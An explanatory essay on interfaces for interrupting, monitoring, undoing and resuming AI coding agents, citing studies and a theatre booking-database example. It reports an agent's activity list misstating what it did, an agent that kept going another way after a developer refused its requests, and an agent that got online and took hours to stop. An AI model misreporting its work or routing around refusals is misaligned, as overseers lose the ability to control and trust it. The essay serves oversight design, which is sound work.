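*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines the interfaces of 22 agent systems, including several coding agents. It distinguishes interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user does some of the work directly. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, lets the user take control of the browser. Cocoa, a research assistant, lets the user assign individual steps to the agent or to themselves.

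Feng and colleagues point out that such controls depend on whether the agent stops cleanly and what happens to actions that are in progress or just finished. For example, the developer might press stop when the theatre's agent has converted 900 of 2,000 booking records to prices that include tax.

#### Finishing or aborting the current step

If the agent stops at once, 900 records include tax and 1,100 do not, so the program may charge some customers the wrong amount. If it finishes, the records are consistent, but the agent has made the change the developer was trying to prevent. The best solution is to have the database treat all 2,000 changes as a single unit, so that abandoning the step also reverses the first 900. For a similar reason, Toyota's line continues to a fixed position before stopping. An agent that is only reading files can stop immediately.

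A stop command must also reach any other work the agent has started. In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose that when a user changes the instructions, unfinished work and delayed output from the old version should no longer have any effect, while anything still valid should carry over to the new one. When they replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents on a system that does this, it released no obsolete output.

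An alarm does not help much if nobody can stop the process quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a problem with a training run within minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours after the alert to end the run manually (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

#### Showing what the agent has done

The developer needs to know which records have changed to decide what to do next, and the agent's own account may be wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a small study in which one agent's activity list gave 4 July as a trip's start date, but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected 9 July. The display should therefore be based on the actual changes to files and records. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted a lasting log of the agent's activity, and 45.8% wanted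 to see more clearly what it had accessed.

More detail does not always help, since 42.1% sometimes read less of an agent's displayed reasoning, or skipped it, because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. After an interruption, a short list of completed, unfinished and irreversible actions would probably be more useful than a full transcript.

#### Undoing it

Claude Code can restore files to an earlier state if the agent changed them with its own editing tools. Anthropic's documentation warns that this does not reverse changes made by commands the agent runs in the command line. Anthropic's *File checkpointing* adds that the feature does not track edits by subagents, which are additional agents that take over parts of a task. A developer who clicks "undo" may therefore recover the program but not the 900 booking records. An undo control should show in advance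 which changes it will not reverse.

Some actions cannot be undone at all. If the agent has emailed customers about the new prices, the theatre can only send a correction.

#### Resuming the task

Many agent systems save checkpoints, records of a task's state from which the agent can resume. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a widely used system, LangGraph, that repeats every step after the chosen checkpoint, including actions that affect other software. If the theatre's agent emailed customers after the checkpoint, it could email them again. Another system skips tasks that the checkpoint records as completed, though it can still repeat a task that was completed but not recorded.

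The agent also has to understand what the interruption changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six AI models on web tasks in which the user added, revised or withdrew a request midway. The models often continued with outdated assumptions. If the developer says that gift vouchers should keep their old prices, the agent must leave the remaining vouchers alone and find the ones it has already changed. Before the agent continues, a good interface could have it restate the remaining task and list any completed work it will reverse.

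### When an agent should ask

Interrupting depends on a person noticing a problem, but an agent can also stop and ask. In the February data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and on the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Researchers and developers have proposed several criteria for choosing those moments. In the theatre example, they might work as follows:

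| Criterion | The agent can continue | The agent should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Editing a file that has a backup | Deleting the only copy of old bookings |
| Reach | Changing files within the project | Changing a database that other staff use |
| Cost | Running a one-minute test | Renting computers for a week |
| Uncertainty | The request says which prices to change | The request could include gift vouchers or not |
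| Novelty | Repeating a familiar test | Running an unexpected command unrelated to the task |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion. The same comparison of time spent and time saved shows why. Suppose a question takes the developer half a minute and she always answers it correctly. If an edit has a 20% chance of being wrong and takes two minutes to reverse, asking saves an average of 0.4 minutes, less than the question takes. If deleting the bookings has a 0.1% chance of being wrong but a mistake would create 10,000 minutes of work, asking saves an average of ten minutes. Even if she caught only 13.6% of such errors, asking would still save almost a minute and a half.

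Requiring approval for every irreversible action might not produce many prompts. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, although it used its own AI to classify the actions, and that AI did not always have information about their consequences. Practitioners already seem to consider whether an action can be undone, since 76.6% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain greater privileges. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how.

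Some proposals combine several criteria. *A2H* (2026) would have an agent call a person when it is not confident about its next action, when the action is irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop or has reached its step limit. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that asks before it sends an email, submits a form or buys something, and whenever it is unsure, but not before an ordinary web search. Asking whenever the system is unsure is cautious about each action, but it could produce so many prompts that people stop reading them.

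Reviewers who judge actions one at a time can also miss the harm that actions cause together. Saving customers' addresses in the project folder may be harmless, and so may publishing the folder, but doing both exposes the addresses. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes a prompt that links the requested action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence.

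#### Tests of when to ask

Zhou and colleagues tested a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time a task takes. It balances the time people spend checking against the time they would lose finding a mistake and having the agent redo everything from that step on. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has only a 21% chance of completing 30 steps without an error. If it makes a mistake at step 3 and nobody checks until the end, it has to redo 28 steps. With a check after step 10, it has to redo only eight.

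In an experiment with 48 people, this schedule reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 participants preferred it. The tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking game, with simulated agents whose speed and errors the researchers controlled. In their model, the researchers also assumed that a person who checks the work will recognise whether it is right. In their earlier study, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials, and people who are used to approving prompts might miss many more.

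The best time for an agent to ask a question also depends on how much the interruption burdens the person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can either search for missing information or ask a busy person. In one example, the agent should ask immediately if the burden is at most 1.5 units, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. This is a mathematical result, so it does not show how well real agents estimate the burden of interrupting somebody.

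#### What a refusal covers

When a person refuses a request, the agent also needs to know what the refusal covers. After one developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether it was still respecting his limits. An agent that cannot use one command may reasonably try a safer one, but if the developer at the theatre refuses a command that alters the database, she probably does not want the agent to alter it with a different command.

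Salerno and colleagues want interfaces to let people choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Claude Code's automated check also limits how long an agent can keep looking for alternatives by returning the decision to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.
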